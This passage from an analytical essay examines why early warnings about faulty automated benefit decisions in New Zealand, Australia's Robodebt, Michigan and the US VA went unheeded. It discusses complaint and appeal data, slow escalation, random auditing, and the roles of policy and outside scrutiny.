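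The software applied the law as written, including the drafting error. Policy staff had assumed that the winter payment was safe and never wrote the exemption. On 30 April, two days after the payments began, an employee asked about a suspension. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months. Each time, they were told that the system was operating as the legislation intended, an answer the ministry's review called "technically correct", the Otago Daily Times reports. Senior leaders did not hear of the problem until 13 August.

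The backlog arose because the ministry expected a third of respondents to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, so staff had 2.4 times as many changed files to assess as planned. Fewer than half of the reviews arrived online. A software patch also disrupted the emails notifying clients of a waiting letter, which led to more calls to the same staff.

People wrongly lost their payments because, once the deadline passed, the software treated a form the ministry had not yet read as one the client had never sent. If the software had held every suspension while an unread form was on file, the ministry would still have had a backlog of paperwork, but few wrongful suspensions. It would have overpaid some people for a few weeks, but it could have corrected that later.

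### What complaints and appeals can reveal

People affected by an automated decision check it without being paid, and they often know facts that no reviewer has. Most of them never complain, but a large fault can still show up in the complaints. Suppose a benefit agency sends out 40 wrong decisions on an ordinary day and one wronged claimant in 20 complains, which makes two complaints a day. If a new fault adds 600 wrong decisions a day, complaints rise to 32, and a manager with a simple daily count would see the increase at once.

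A weekly count of complaints can fail to reveal a small fault. If the fault adds 20 wrong decisions a day, weekly complaints rise from 10 to 15, and an ordinary week reaches 15 by chance about one time in twelve. But if staff record what each complaint is about, they will see five in one week about a payment that normally draws none. New Zealand's winter payment is an example. Questions about it arrived soon after a change in the law and came from people in the same situation, but the ministry handled them as individual concerns.

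Appeals are more informative than complaints because an independent person has looked at the evidence, but they are a poor guide to the overall error rate. In Australia, the tribunal ruled on averaging in 545 cases, about one for every 700 people with a debt, and rejected it in 79% of them. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among everyone else could have been lower. In Michigan, the error rate in the first review of computer-made findings was almost exactly what the appeals had suggested, but the rate in the later batch was about half that. An agency that wants the true rate has to check a random sample of uncontested decisions.

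For a fixed rule, however, the reasons given in a single appeal can matter more than the appeal rate. A tribunal's finding that averaged income cannot prove a debt applies to every debt calculated that way, whereas a finding that a clerk misread one file is little evidence of errors in others. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also called for important first-instance decisions to be published so that other claimants and their lawyers could use them.

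Complaints rarely expose errors that benefit the person who would have to complain. A family that receives $22,692 by mistake may not know anything is wrong and has no reason to ask. Survivors who have just won their claim are also unlikely to report a paragraph missing from their letter. For errors like the VA's, random checks are needed to find what complaints found, or could have found, in other cases.

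### Why the warnings did not travel

The agencies differed in size and purpose, but they lost early warnings in similar ways.

| Case | Early warning | What the agency did with it | Time until it accepted there was a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Tribunal rulings from 2016 | Left the method unchanged | About three years |
| Michigan | Fraud findings that failed on appeal | Kept issuing automatic findings until 2015 | About two years from the start of the system |
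| VA letters | An analyst's report in April 2020 | Closed it the same month | Nearly five years |
| New Zealand winter payment | A staff query on 30 April 2026 | Replied that the system was working as intended | 15 weeks |

In New Zealand and at the VA, someone did look into the warning and correctly found that the software was following its rules. But a reviewer who only compares a system's output with its specification cannot catch an error in the specification, however carefully they work. Somebody also has to compare the output with what the law or policy was supposed to achieve, and frontline staff are often the first to see the difference. The New Zealand query came from an employee in much the same position as the hypothetical call-centre worker who could see a wrong deduction but could not stop it.

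Moving the burden of proof to claimants also distorted the evidence of the system's accuracy. Suppose an agency sends 1,000 debt notices, of which 800 are false, and 30% of the people wrongly billed prove it. The agency cancels 240 debts and lets 760 stand. Its records then show an error rate of 24%, when the true rate is 80%, because the agency counts a debt as correct if the person gave up or never opened the letter. If responding were harder, fewer people would prove the error and the recorded rate would be even lower.

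New Zealand's review shows how little an agency may know about the results of its own decisions. When journalists asked in August how many people had lost payments because of the backlog, the ministry could not tell them because the information was in individual client files. Staff later went through 51,000 of these files by hand, which would have taken more than 4,000 hours at a guess of five minutes per file. With a field recording whether a form had arrived before each suspension, the ministry could have checked the number daily.

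Collecting such data costs money, and an agency has less reason to pay for it when claimants bear most of the loss. Robodebt was a budget measure meant to recover money, so a false debt looked like a success in the government's accounts until someone overturned it.

### Was policy the real cause?

One objection to treating these cases as failures of oversight is that politicians and senior officials chose the faulty rules. On this view, better monitoring would have made little difference, because the systems did what their owners wanted or what the law required.

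The objection is strongest for Robodebt. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, in a passage quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. More attentive clerks or a clearer dashboard would not have helped much, because the people who hid the problem had already noticed it and those who needed to act had reasons not to. Her recommendations on legal advice are consistent with this. One would require officials who leave draft advice unfinished to document the decision and their reasons within three months.

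Policy also explains how the New Zealand errors began. The bill became law in just over five weeks, and opposition parties blame the rush. According to the Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility'*, the minister, Louise Upston, replied that the omission happened "significantly earlier" in the policy's development, and that the review had not found that a normal committee stage would have prevented it. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) also blames staff cuts. More staff would have shortened the backlog, but with 2.4 times the expected number of changed files, even an office with spare capacity could have fallen behind.

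Slow escalation, rather than policy, explains how long the winter payment error lasted. Staff took 105 days to get the problem from the first query to the senior leaders, and the ministry then restored the payments within about two days. If the first query had reached someone with authority in a week, most of the 15 weeks of harm would not have happened, even with the same drafting mistake. Faster escalation would probably also have reduced the harm from the VA's letters, because an analyst had reported their defects before most of the affected survivors applied.

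Michigan falls between these cases. A data fault caused some of the false accusations, but managers had also adopted a policy of letting software issue fraud findings that no employee had checked. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the data fault or the oversight policy was to blame.

When an agency's leaders want to keep a faulty rule, someone outside the agency has to check it. Australia already had an ombudsman and a tribunal, but the Robodebt royal commissioner found the country's institutional checks ineffective. The tribunal could set aside individual debts but could not stop the department from issuing more notices. The commission therefore recommended a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and a legal duty on agency heads to help the ombudsman investigate. Agencies still needed outside scrutiny after Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation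 in the Targeted Compliance Framework* examined whether two agencies had acted lawfully when they used automated processes to cancel job seekers' income support. One of them was Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt.
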